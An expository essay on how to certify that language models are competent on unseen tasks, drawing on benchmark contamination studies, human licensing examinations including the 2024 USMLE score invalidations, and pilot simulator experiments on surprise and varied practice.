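# Testing Whether Language Models Are Competent on Tasks They Were Not Trained On

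## What it means to certify competence on unseen tasks

The people who build, buy and regulate language models judge them largely by tests. A model can pass a test because it has the skill the test was designed to measure, or because its training data contained the same problems with their answers. The score is the same either way, but the results differ on problems that nobody has tried on the model, which make up most of the work people want from it. Certifying competence on unseen tasks means giving good reasons to expect the model to handle them.

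In an old riddle, two fathers and two sons go fishing and catch three fish, and each of them gets one. This is possible because there are only three people: a grandfather, his son and his grandson. If they catch four fish instead, there is no trick, and the answer is that there are four people. A model that solves the first version but gives the same three-person answer to the second, leaving one fish unexplained, has failed a much easier problem than the one it solved.

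Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, put thirty such pairs to nine language models, ten times each. The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred adults showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5% of the genuine riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. None of the models ran in extended reasoning mode, in which a model writes out long working before it answers, so the figures don't measure the best these models could do.

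Success on the genuine riddles was weaker evidence of competence than it seemed, because the models partly relied on memory. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and told it to continue word for word. Two of the models reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and to fail its altered version. It was impossible to tell from the correct answers alone how much memory contributed.

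### Training, benchmarks and scores

Developers first adjust billions of numbers inside a language model until it becomes good at predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes how they then adjust it further on worked examples and, for models that reason at length, on problems whose answers a computer can check. Learning how to solve a riddle and learning its solution both improve prediction, so the prediction stage does not distinguish between them.

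A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for marking answers. Each problem is an *item*, and the score is usually the share of items the model gets right. The score matters mainly as evidence about the *task family*, which is the whole set of problems that a claim of competence covers, tested or not. If the items are a fair sample of the family and the model has had no more exposure to them than to the rest of the family, its score is a reasonable estimate of its success on the untested problems. If either condition fails, the estimate is unreliable.

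Readers tend to infer the wider claim without noticing. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) points out that people read a word like "reasoning" as if it described a person, and infer a whole set of related abilities. A person who can explain a hard proof can nearly always count, but the same inference about a model needs its own evidence. Researchers make the same mistake when they report benchmark results as though they were the capability itself, a habit that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticises.

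*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Testers can guard against it by using *held-out items*, which were deliberately kept out of the data used to train or tune the model, or *fresh items*, which were written or published after the training data was collected. Fresh items are not a complete defence, because a riddle written yesterday may be a near copy of one that has circulated for decades.

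The other approach is to change a known problem slightly to produce a *variant*, like the four fish. *Brittleness* is failure on variants that are no harder than problems the same candidate solves. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) includes a variant of a puzzle about three ants at the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random and walks, and the chance that some pair collides is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants go clockwise, so the chance is zero, yet models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. This is partly due to the variant's wording, in which the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". One model explicitly took this to mean that they choose a direction at random. Failure on a variant is evidence of brittleness only if the variant's text is as clear as the original's.

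### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge underlying an ability, from performance, what a person does on some occasion. The distinction helps in interpreting failures. A native speaker of English who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers should apply the distinction to machines, as psychologists already do to infants and animals. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they drop their toys because of clumsy hands rather than ignorance of gravity. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm that competence is missing. A chimpanzee's vocal tract may be unfit for English, so researchers taught one sign language, and it still failed to acquire the grammar.

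Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance from competence without using the word "knowledge", which is awkward to apply to a computer program. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without being competent, and a competent student who panics can perform badly.

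*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy can overstate a model's competence in one input format and understate the same model's competence in another. Each of its 480 puzzles shows coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model of 2025, received the grids as tables of numbers and got 75.6% right, against 73% for people who saw pictures. The model also had to state its rule. For about 27% of its correct grids, the stated rule was wrong or fitted the examples without capturing the idea behind the puzzle, compared with about 7% for people. When o3 received pictures instead, its accuracy fell to 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles.

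The rule a model states is imperfect evidence of how it reached its answer, because it may have used a different one, though rule and grid agreed in over 90% of the cases the team checked. An unintended rule is also not always a defect. For example, one model's rule sorted shapes by the code numbers that stood for their colours. Such a rule may work while the numbering stays the same, but it fails if someone renumbers the colours. Whether that makes it a defect depends on whether the task family includes renumbered grids.

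Failure on a variant can also be misleading. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle about 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they easily can, since each purple one can meet a yellow one and all become maroon. Models did much worse on easy versions like this than on the originals. The researchers then moved the easy logic into a new setting, with football fans who switch teams when they meet. Across 64 such problems, every model did better in the new setting than on the easy version in the old wording. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, and o3 from 75% to 80%, a gain of only about three problems. At least some of the failures therefore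 happened because a model followed a remembered solution even though it could do the reasoning.

Not everyone accepts that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes Katzir's view that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault", because extra time and resources can help a person recover from a slip but do nothing for a model. That was a fair description of models that answered at once, but it does not fit later ones. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that filled in a blank in a sentence incorrectly after a few internal steps of computation and correctly after more, with the same weights and question.

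The two errors have different consequences for certification. *Certification* is a justified statement that a candidate meets a stated standard over a stated task family. The user of a certificate depends on how the model performs, so if the family includes altered versions of famous puzzles, a model that stumbles over them misses the standard, however well it reasons about football fans. Competence matters because it gives a reason to expect success on untested items. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports that Harding and Sharadin build this into their definition of a capability, which requires that under suitable conditions the model would succeed reliably when it "tries", and that its success not be a coincidence of the kind that memorised answers produce.

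### Four degrees of "unseen"

A problem can be new to a model in several ways. Suppose a model's training data contained many sums of two three-digit numbers, including 347 + 285 = 632, and a story in which Mia has 347 stickers, buys 285 more and ends up with 632. Suppose the data contained no puzzles with missing digits and nothing about bookkeeping.

| Degree of novelty | Test problem | Answer |
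|---|---|---|
| New item of a familiar type | 416 + 379 | 795 |
| Variant of a known item | Mia has 347 stickers and gives 285 away. How many are left? | 62 |
| New type of task in a known field | Fill in the missing digits: 3_7 + 28_ = 632 | 4 and 5 |
| New field | A shop's ledger lists takings of 347 and 285 and a total of 623. What probably went wrong? | Someone swapped two digits of 632 |

Plain sums test whether a model has a method for addition or only a store of answers. Millière and Rathkopf's example of a system without competence at addition is a giant lookup table of memorised sums. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a table with the answers to nine tenths of them would score about 90% on pairs drawn at random. It would fail only on the pairs it lacks, so a test has to use those to show that the table has no method.

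The sticker variant requires only subtraction, which the model may have practised thousands of times. It is hard because it resembles a story whose answer is 632. The missing-dig variant requires the model to run the familiar procedure backwards. Since 7 plus the last digit must end in 2, that digit is 5, and the carried 1 then fixes the other. The ledger variant requires knowledge that practice at addition doesn't supply. The written total is 9 too low, and swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so bookkeepers treat such a gap as a sign of swapped digits.

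These degrees measure distance from the training data, not difficulty. The football fans are a new item of a familiar type and the altered chameleons are only a variant of a known item, yet the models did worse on the chameleons, although the logic was identical. The degrees also depend on what the training data contained, which outsiders can seldom inspect. A model that explains the ledger correctly may have applied its arithmetic to a new field, or its training data may have included a bookkeeping manual.

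### An average, a floor, or no failures

Whether a test can certify a model depends on the claim being certified. The claim might be that the model performs well on average over a task family, that it reaches a minimum level on every kind of problem in the family, or that it never fails. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) treats evaluation as an inference from a limited number of observed answers to a property of the model over the whole family, and each of these claims concerns a different property. Let *e(t)* be the model's error rate on problems of kind *t*, and *w(t)* the share of such problems in the work. A claim about the average sets an upper limit on the sum of *w(t)e(t)* over all kinds. A claim about the minimum level sets an upper limit on the largest *e(t)*. A claim of no failures requires a correct answer on every item.

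Of the 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers in the earlier example, exactly 801 add up to 1,000. A model that got all of those sums wrong and every other sum right would average 99.9%, and a random test of a few hundred sums would probably miss the fault. To establish a minimum accuracy on each kind of problem, a tester has to list the kinds beforehand and draw enough items from each. The certificate doesn't cover any kind missing from the list.

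An average can hide large differences between kinds of task. On genuine and altered riddles combined, the nine models tested by Fascendini and colleagues scored 67.9% and people scored 65.8%. Their floors were also close, since each group got about half right on its weaker kind. But people were weaker on the genuine riddles and models on the altered ones, which anyone choosing between them needs to know. The models also differed among themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.0% on the genuine riddles and 86.0% on the altered ones, and was the only model that would have met a floor of 80% on both. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.7% on the genuine riddles but 34.6% on the altered ones.

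A claim that a model never fails is much harder to establish. For three-digit addition, a tester could check it by running all 810,000 sums, at least if the program always gives the same answer to the same question. Nobody can run every sum for numbers of any length. Wu and colleagues observe that if nothing is known about how a model works, another model could match it on every tested item and differ on the rest. A perfect score on a finite test therefore does not rule out failures elsewhere, unless something besides the score connects the tested items to the untested ones.

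## How licensing examinations test human professionals

A licensing board sees a candidate answer a few hundred questions and must then decide whether to let that person treat patients or design buildings for decades. Boards connect the tested work with the untested work mainly through how they build their examinations, and partly through research on what successful candidates do afterwards. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) covers both. A licence is a government's permission to practise, which about 30% of American workers need, while "certification" usually means a voluntary mark of more advanced skill. Both are certificates in the wider sense of a justified claim about a task family. Besides passing the examination, most candidates must complete a course of study and supervised work, such as a doctor's residency, and pilots go through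 checks in simulators.

### From the job to the questions

Building a licensing examination starts with a job analysis. Experienced practitioners list the tasks of the profession, and a representative sample of its members then rate how often they do each task and how much it matters. Such a list can miss the judgement that links one task to the next, so some boards start instead from the problems practitioners have to solve and the settings where they meet them. In medicine this might produce a grid of settings, such as wards and emergency departments, against skills, such as medical knowledge and communication. Margolis and colleagues advise boards to repeat the analysis about every seven to ten years, but sometimes a board has to act sooner. When guidelines on hormone replacement therapy changed in the early 2000s, the organisers of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)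 reviewed their questions on the subject.

The board uses the job analysis to draw up a blueprint, which sets each topic's share of the examination. A rare emergency may deserve more questions than its frequency alone would justify, so the questions are not a random sample of the work. A score therefore estimates how well a candidate would do on the blueprint's mix of problems, which may differ from the mix a particular doctor sees.

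An American court has thrown out a test for lack of this groundwork. In 1996, African American and Hispanic teacher candidates sued over New York's teacher certification test, which their groups passed at less than 80% of the majority's rate. The court found that the test's developer had not started from an analysis of what teachers do, had tried out questions on college students instead of working teachers, and had set the pass mark without defining minimum competence. It later accepted a new test of reading and writing, although its own expert raised almost the same objections. Margolis and colleagues suspect that the judge found it harder to deny that every teacher needs to read and write.

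Subject experts then write the items. Most have been multiple-choice since the 1960s, because that format covers many topics in a fixed time. Before scoring a new item, the board tries it out by placing it unscored among the scored ones. The trial shows how hard the item is and whether strong candidates do better on it than weak ones. If strong candidates do worse, the answer key may be wrong or the text ambiguous, so the trial can catch wording like that in the clockwise ants example. Analysts also look for items on which groups of equal overall ability score differently, and experts then judge whether the content is unfair. Sometimes the content is fair despite the difference. For example, female oncologists more often treat breast cancer and male oncologists prostate cancer, which may explain a difference on questions about either.

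### Unseen items, pass marks and equating

Items that pass the trial go into a secure bank. Candidates may study the blueprint but not the bank, so they can prepare for chest pain in general but not for the specific case on the examination. Licensing examinations therefore mostly use the mildest form of novelty, a new item of a familiar type. Using new items protects against *preknowledge*, where a candidate has seen the items beforehand and can pass by remembering the answers.

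The protection weakens as questions are reused. Computer-adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the answers so far, tend to reuse the most informative questions unless the board limits how often each may appear. Some people also steal questions. A proctor at a bar examination caught a candidate, who worked for a test-preparation company, trying to leave with questions on scratch paper. An investigation uncovered about 100 stolen questions, and the examiners successfully sued the company in 2006. Some medical boards now let certified specialists answer questions at home throughout the year and show them the correct answer immediately. Those boards cannot count on reusing a question, so they write and try out new ones every year.

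Most boards set the pass mark using some form of the Angoff method. A panel of experts estimates, for each item, what share of minimally qualified candidates would get it right. If the average estimate over 200 items is 0.65, the pass mark is 130. These estimates are hard to make, because experts who qualified long ago may expect too much of a beginner or may not realise how intensively candidates now prepare. Boards often show the panel how many candidates would fail at its proposed mark and let it reconsider.

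The board also has to keep that standard constant across forms of the test, which it does by *equating* them. Suppose a second form shares 50 items with the first. If two groups of candidates do equally well on the shared items but the second group averages three marks fewer on the rest, the second form is probably three marks harder, and its pass mark should be about 127. This works only while the shared items stay secret. If they leak, the second group looks more able than it is, the new items look harder than they are, and the pass mark drops for everyone, including candidates who never saw a leaked question.

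Even with a sensible pass mark, some people pass who should fail and others fail who should pass, and the board cannot tell which. Retakes make false passes more common. If a candidate below the standard has a 20% chance of passing each time and learns nothing in between, the chance of passing at least once in three sittings is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

Passing on the total score is weak evidence of competence in any single topic, since a candidate can make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. Failing candidates often ask for scores by topic, but Margolis and colleagues warn that these usually rest on too few questions to be reliable. Such an examination supports claims about a candidate's average competence much better than claims about their minimum competence across topics.

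### Kane's argument from score to licence

The measurement theorist Michael Kane divided the reasoning behind a test-based decision into four inferences. The argument for the decision is only as strong as the weakest inference, because all four have to hold.

*Scoring* is the inference from a candidate's answers to a score. It requires correct marking keys, standard conditions and sound equating, and it assumes that the candidate had no prior knowledge of the items. *Generalization* is the inference from that score to the score the candidate would get over all the items the board might have asked. The evidence for it is broad coverage of the blueprint and high *reliability*, which is roughly the expected correlation between scores on two equivalent forms. *Extrapolation* is the inference from performance on the test to performance in the work it stands for. A job analysis helps to justify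 it, but the strongest evidence comes from following candidates into practice. The final inference is the *decision* to grant or refuse a licence, which depends on the pass mark and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Boards control most of what the first two inferences depend on. Extrapolation is harder to support, because a doctor who picks the right treatment on a screen may not give it on a busy ward. Patient care also depends on communication, teamwork and whether patients follow advice.

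Making an examination more like the work can make its scores a better guide to performance at work, but it can also change what the scores measure. Doctors look something up for about 30% of the patients they see, which is a reason to let candidates do so too. In a randomised experiment from 2017, Lipner and colleagues found that access to an electronic reference did not lower doctors' scores or change what the test measured. The test had a time limit, and they suggested that without one it might have measured skill at searching, and that someone with no medical training could perhaps have passed.

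### Case specificity

*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) states as an established finding that solving one clinical problem is a poor predictor of solving another. Researchers call this *case specificity*, where a case is one patient or situation, usually with several questions attached. A theory of clinical reasoning, which the paper uses to design test questions rather than to explain this finding, suggests one possible reason. According to the theory, clinicians keep separate networks of knowledge for different problems, so an ear, nose and throat specialist uses one network for a patient with vertigo and another for a patient with a lump in the neck.

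The correlation between scores on different cases rarely exceeds 0.1 to 0.3, according to Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how many cases a test then needs. Let *r* be the correlation between scores on any two cases, and treat each score as the sum of a general part, which the candidate carries from case to case, and a part peculiar to the case. If each score has a variance of 1, the general part accounts for *r* and the rest for 1 − *r*. Over *n* cases, the general parts add up in step and contribute *n*²*r* to the variance of the total. The peculiar parts partly cancel out and contribute only *n*(1 − *r*). The reliability of the total is the general share:

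*R* = *n*²*r* / [*n*²*r* + *n*(1 − *r*)] = *nr* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

With *r* = 0.2, one case has a reliability of 0.2. Eight cases give 1.6/2.4, or about 0.67, and sixteen give 3.2/4, or 0.8. Reaching 0.9 takes 36 cases. The formula assumes that the cases come from the same task family and correlate about equally. Sixteen chest pain cases might give a very reliable score from which a board could learn nothing about how the candidate would treat a burn.

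Some certificates depend on performance in a single case. Dankbaar and colleagues studied a two-week emergency course that Dutch trainee family doctors must pass before they start work in an emergency department. At the end, each trainee takes a knowledge test and spends 15 minutes on one scenario while one examiner watches. Of the 144 trainees in the study, 12 failed the scenario. Examiners who watched the same performance on video often disagreed, and the correlation between their overall ratings was only 0.50. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the ratings of four examiners would raise that to 0.80, but this would only give a more reliable measure of how the trainee handled that one patient.

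*Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) analysed a longer test, taken by 439 students in South Korea. Each student had 12 minutes at each of eight stations. Seven stations had trained people playing patients and one had a manikin, and an examiner marked about 20 checklist items at each. Reliability was between 0.69 and 0.71 on the four days of the examination, close to the 0.67 in the example above.

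The researchers nevertheless concluded that adding checklist items would improve reliability more than adding cases, although their own figures support the opposite conclusion. Differences between cases explained at most about 2% of the variation in marks, and differences between items explained more than half. But the 2% measures whether some cases were harder than others for everyone, whereas case specificity means that one student does better on one case and another student on another. On the first day, case specificity accounted for 2.60% of the variation and students' general ability for 1.45%. Both numbers are small because they describe marks on single checklist items, where much of the variation is noise. Averaging over about 20 items cuts that noise from 42.58% to about 2.1%, so the reliability of one case is 1.45/(1.45 + 2.60 + 2.1), or 0.236. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives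 0.71 for eight cases, the same reliability that the researchers found that day.

On the same figures, doubling the items in each case would raise the reliability to about 0.76, and doubling the cases would raise it to about 0.83. With eight cases, no number of extra items could raise it above 0.82, which is below the 0.90 that Park and colleagues give as the usual expectation for certification. Adding cases costs more, since each one needs its own examiners and actors, but it improves reliability more than adding questions about the same patient.

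### Do better scores mean better practice?

Ideally, a licensing board would compare how competently people who pass and people who fail do the job, but it cannot, because those who fail never practise. Specialist certification in medicine is voluntary, so researchers can compare certified doctors with uncertified ones.

Margolis and colleagues report that in 2002 Norcini and colleagues compared deaths among heart attack patients treated by certified and uncertified doctors. Mortality was 19% lower among patients whose internist or cardiologist held a certificate. This difference is relative, so if 15% of the uncertified doctors' patients had died, for example, about 12% of the certified doctors' patients would have died. Patients were not randomly assigned to doctors, and certified doctors may work in better hospitals or differ in other ways. A certificate also reflects extra training, not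 just a passed examination.

Other studies compare doctors' examination scores with the care they give. Holmboe and colleagues found in 2008 that patients of internists in the top quarter of scores had 17% higher odds of receiving diabetes care in line with guidelines than patients of those in the bottom quarter. The difference is modest. If the bottom quarter's patients received such care half the time, the top quarter's would receive it about 54% of the time. In Quebec, Tamblyn and colleagues found that scores on licensing and certification examinations still predicted some measures of preventive care and disease management four to seven years later. Such studies include only people who passed, so they cannot show how much worse those who failed would have done.

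Policy changes allow a somewhat better comparison. When internal medicine began to require some doctors to renew their certificates, researchers compared them with very similar doctors who were exempt. Medicare, the public insurer, spent $167 less per patient each year when the doctor had to renew, with no loss of quality. This is evidence about the requirement as a whole and doesn't show what a particular score means.

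Margolis and colleagues consider the accumulated evidence convincing. They have an interest in that conclusion, since Margolis works for the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), and Lipner works for the American Board of Internal Medicine and took part in some of the research. Kane gives such correlations little weight because the outcome measure needs a validity argument of its own. Low spending or compliance with a guideline is not the same as good medicine. Still, the studies make it unlikely that the examinations measure only skill at taking examinations. They support predictions about groups of doctors much better than predictions about one doctor with one patient.

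### The invalidated scores of 2024

All of this research assumes that the first of Kane's inferences holds. USMLE (2024) announced on 31 January that it had found "a pattern of anomalous exam performance associated with Nepal" and was invalidating the scores of a group of examinees suspected of having seen live questions beforehand. The examinees would have to take new validation examinations.

The Hospitalist (2024) described the evidence from the NBME's court filings. After anonymous tips, the NBME's analysts looked in early 2023 at test centres in Jordan, Nepal and Pakistan, and found the most extreme results at Nepal's only centre. Its average score on Step 1, the first of the examination's three parts, was 240 in 2022. No other centre among more than 400 worldwide averaged above 227. Examinees there also answered unusually fast. The number sitting Step 1 at the centre rose from 281 in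 2019 to 662 in 2022, with increases in the months before new questions entered the question bank. Investigators also found online posts that suggested groups were collecting and sharing questions. Some posts advised examinees to use the full time to avoid suspicion.

Shared mistakes are harder to explain innocently than a high average or quick answers, which could both come from an unusually able or well-prepared group. Good candidates choose the same correct answers because they know the material, but that doesn't explain why they would choose the same wrong ones. If two people independently miss a question with four equally tempting wrong options, they have a one in four chance of picking the same one. The chance of this happening on ten such questions in a row is about one in a million. Real options are not equally tempting, and students of the same teachers may share misconceptions,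 so the analysts compared the results with those of a baseline group. The great majority of examinees with a statistically significant number of matching wrong answers had taken the test in Nepal.

In all, the programme questioned the scores of 832 people: 618 on one Step, 202 on two and 12 on all three. One of them was Latika Giri, a doctor from Kathmandu who had taken Step 1 in Nepal, Step 2 in India and Step 3 in Connecticut. The NBME alleged that her answers were improbably similar to other people's, her performance was unusually high and her response times were abnormal. She denied cheating and sued the NBME for discrimination, on behalf of herself and others. MDedge's *Nepali IMG Sues NBME for Invalidating USMLE Scores in Cheating Scandal* details her complaint ("IMG" stands for international medical graduate).

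Examinees could ask for reconsideration, retake the test, or do nothing and lose access to the examination for three years. According to the complaint, the first two options each meant giving up the right to sue, and all three would keep people out of medical practice for at least a year. Nepali doctors quoted in the South China Morning Post's *‘Discrimination’: Nepal doctors outraged after US licensing exam invalidates their scores* objected that linking Nepal with cheating unfairly cast doubt on years of training.

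The NBME replied that it had acted on evidence about the scores, not nationality. In February 2024 Judge Christopher Cooper refused to restore the scores while the case continued, citing the danger to patients if unqualified people became doctors. Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025) reports that he dismissed the suit in January 2025 because Giri and a second plaintiff had signed releases and had not stated a valid discrimination claim. The dismissal did not settle whether Giri had seen any of the questions.

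Most of this evidence describes a group, and even a very suspicious group may include honest people. A more direct check on one person is to compare their answers to items that may have leaked with their answers to equally difficult items that could not have. A gap between the two would suggest preknowledge, since skill alone should not produce one. The rush to take the test before new items arrived is consistent with people relying on leaked ones, but it shows only when they took the test, not how they answered. A validation examination comes closer to the direct check, provided its own items have stayed secret. Even then, a lower score does not prove cheating, since people forget things in the months after an examination.

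### Cloning items from templates

One defence against leaks is to have so many items that nobody could memorise a useful share of them. Test developers try to do this with *templates*, which are problems with blanks for names, numbers or conditions. An example is "A patient weighing __ kg needs __ mg of a drug per kg. The solution contains __ mg per ml. How many ml should you give?" A computer can fill in the blanks to produce hundreds or thousands of items, often within seconds.

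Clones of this kind are solved by the same method but are not always equally hard. With 60 kg, 5 mg and 100 mg, the answer is 3 ml, which most people could work out in their heads. With 73 kg, 1.5 mg and 40 mg, it is about 2.74 ml, and many would want a calculator. In clinical cases it is harder to predict how a change will affect difficulty, because a different age or symptom may point to a different diagnosis.

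There is little evidence from human candidates. Margolis and colleagues cite one study, by Gierl and colleagues in 2016, in which generated items performed much like other items. They also report that attempts to predict an item's difficulty from its features, or from other items made with the same template, have not gone well. A board therefore still has to try out each clone on candidates, which removes much of the gain in speed. If it skipped this trial, some candidates could fail because they happened to draw the harder clones. Almost nobody has shown that clones are fit for high-stakes tests without careful selection and editing.

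There is also little evidence that clones solve the security problem, since few studies, if any, have shown that seeing one item from a template gives a candidate no advantage on the next. Some of that advantage may be fair, because a candidate who practises the dosage problem may learn how to calculate doses. But a candidate may also learn only to multiply the first two numbers and divide by the third, and would then get every clone right without knowing what to do when the label gives the concentration in another unit.

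## When trained professionals meet variations on practised problems

Experiments with airline pilots show that certified professionals can also fail when a practised problem comes in an unfamiliar form. Pilots practise a set of emergencies in simulators throughout their careers and must pass regular checks to keep flying. At the time of the main experiments, regulations required these checks to use standardised scenarios, so pilots largely knew what to expect. Simulators also let researchers safely present a practised emergency in an unpractised way.

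### Familiar emergencies without a warning

In 2013, Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. According to a press release about the study, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all eighteen responded correctly when emergencies came as they do in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in ways they had not met before. Landman (2019), in *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*, adds that they had trouble recognising and responding correctly to an unexpected wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. In this study and a similar one, pilots also reacted more slowly to unexpected events, and a few reacted exceptionally late.

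A check that used only the familiar presentation would have passed all eighteen pilots. Geven's explanation was that drills leave out the step of recognising the problem. A pilot who knows a wind shear is coming only has to respond, but a pilot in flight must first recognise it.

That extra step makes the unannounced version harder, so failing it is not brittleness in the strict sense. The objection matters less for certification, because real emergencies come unannounced, so success on the announced version is weak evidence of how someone will perform on the job.

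It is also unclear how much of the trouble came from surprise, since Casner and his colleagues did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. In a 2014 experiment, Schroeder and colleagues led pilots to expect one event and then gave them a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Landman reports that 78% made errors in a recovery procedure they had used many times, but the experiment did not include an expected stall for comparison.

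*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) tested twenty airline pilots on the same stall with and without warning. The pilots first reviewed the stall procedure and practised recovering from eight upsets, repeating the last until they got it right. They then flew both test conditions, in an order that varied between pilots. In one, they knew the stall would come at a landmark. In the other, they believed the practice was over and a study of spatial disorientation had begun. The stall then came about five seconds before the landmark, while they were rating their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle levers.

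The researchers scored four parts of the procedure, such as pushing the nose down first and not pulling up again too hard. Fourteen pilots met fewer of the criteria when the stall surprised them, six met the same number, and none met more. On average, the twenty pilots met 1.35 fewer of the four criteria. All of them still recovered without a dramatic loss of height, so an examiner who checked only whether the aircraft recovered would have missed the large drop in how well they followed the procedure.

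The pilots were also looking away from their instruments when the unexpected stall began, so surprise was not the only difference between the two runs. Some missed criteria even when they expected the stall, so the short practice had not made them proficient. Landman and colleagues accept that full proficiency might protect a pilot against surprise.

### Practising in one way or in several

In an experiment published in 2018, Landman and her colleagues next tested whether a different kind of practice would help. Another twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with a propeller on each wing, unlike the airliners they flew at work. If one engine loses power, the other turns and rolls the aircraft towards the weak side. The pilot can resist with the rudder and the ailerons, the panels on the wings that control roll, but these work only while air flows over them fast enough. Below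 about 80 knots, they cannot counter one engine at full power. A pilot who opens the throttle because the speed is dropping can therefore make the turn and roll worse.

Both groups of ten practised for about half an hour, in fourteen runs with engine or rudder failures. The control group practised one kind of failure at a time, repeated the same few runs, and always knew beforehand what would fail and how to respond. The other group practised the failures in mixed order, with changes in the wind, the timing and the side affected. Before the first run of each pair, this group knew only that something would go wrong, and got the explanation afterwards.

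The main test combined the failures. The right engine lost most of its power during take-off from a new airport, the left engine faltered briefly, and the rudder then lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised controlling the aircraft with uneven power, but not landing it in this state. They could land fast, descend steeply with little throttle, or reduce power on the good engine to even out the thrust.

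Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the control group. Of the others in that group, four landed elsewhere and four lost control in the air. Three pilots in the control group opened the throttle when the ailerons stopped working, which made the problem worse. At 80 knots, the good engine's throttle averaged 19% in the varied group and 56% in the control group.

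An experiment this small can show that a difference exists, but not how large it is. If the type of practice had made no difference, chance would split the eleven successful landings among the twenty pilots this unevenly about once in 180 times. But the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100% after varied practice, and from about 3% to 56% after predictable practice. Assignment was also not entirely random, because the researchers moved three pilots to the control group to balance experience. These moves are unlikely to explain the control group's poor results, since two of the three pilots were instructors and the third had unusually long experience of light twin-engined aircraft.

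Two further tests checked other explanations. In one, the airspeed indicator began to show a false loss of speed after take-off, a fault that neither group had practised. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the control group 136. This difference is well within the range expected by chance, so there is no good evidence that varied practice made pilots better at handling surprises in general, though a test with nine usable results in each group could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In the other test, which pilots flew before and after the practice, they landed in a crosswind after a warning that the rudder would fail. The two groups steered similarly both times.

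The experiment is evidence that varied practice can help people apply a principle in a situation they have not practised. Unpredictability, changing conditions and mixed order were all introduced together, so we can't tell which of them helped. The test also followed soon after the practice, so we don't know whether the benefit lasts.

The result matters for testing because the announced landing did not distinguish between two groups that differed greatly on the surprise test. However, the announced landing measured only how much the pilots moved the controls, and the surprise test also involved more failures at once. No pilot flew the combined failures after a warning, so it would take a different design to tell whether the control pilots failed because the events surprised them or because they had never understood uneven thrust. Two in ten is also not an estimate of how airline pilots would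 do in their own aircraft, for which they train far longer than half an hour.

### Having the knowledge and recognising when to use it

Psychologists had already found in the laboratory that people can know a solution without seeing where it applies. In 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a problem about a patient with a stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weaker ray would do nothing. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students first read a story about a general who could not send his whole army down one mined road and instead sent small groups down several roads to meet at a fortress.

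About a tenth of students solved the medical problem without reading the story. Of those who had read it, about three in ten solved the problem unprompted, and about three quarters did so after a hint that the story might help. The hint contained no medical information or new method, so most students could use the idea once they knew it was relevant, but many didn't notice that without help. Pilots tested on announced emergencies get the same kind of hint, so the tests don't measure how well they would respond without one, as they must at work. In later experiments, Gick and Holyoak found that students who compared two such stories and worked out the common principle were more likely to use it, which is one reason to expect varied practice to help.

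Expertise also affects what people notice in a problem. In 1981, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems that involved the same objects, such as blocks on slopes or springs. The doctoral students tended to group problems by the law needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy, even when the objects were different.

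A test can hide this difference if every slope problem needs the same law. A student who has learned "slope, so use this equation" and one who understands the physics will both get full marks. To tell them apart, the examiner needs some slope problems that require a different law, and some problems without slopes that require the familiar one. The control pilots' practice had the same weakness, because within a block they never had to decide which failure they were facing.

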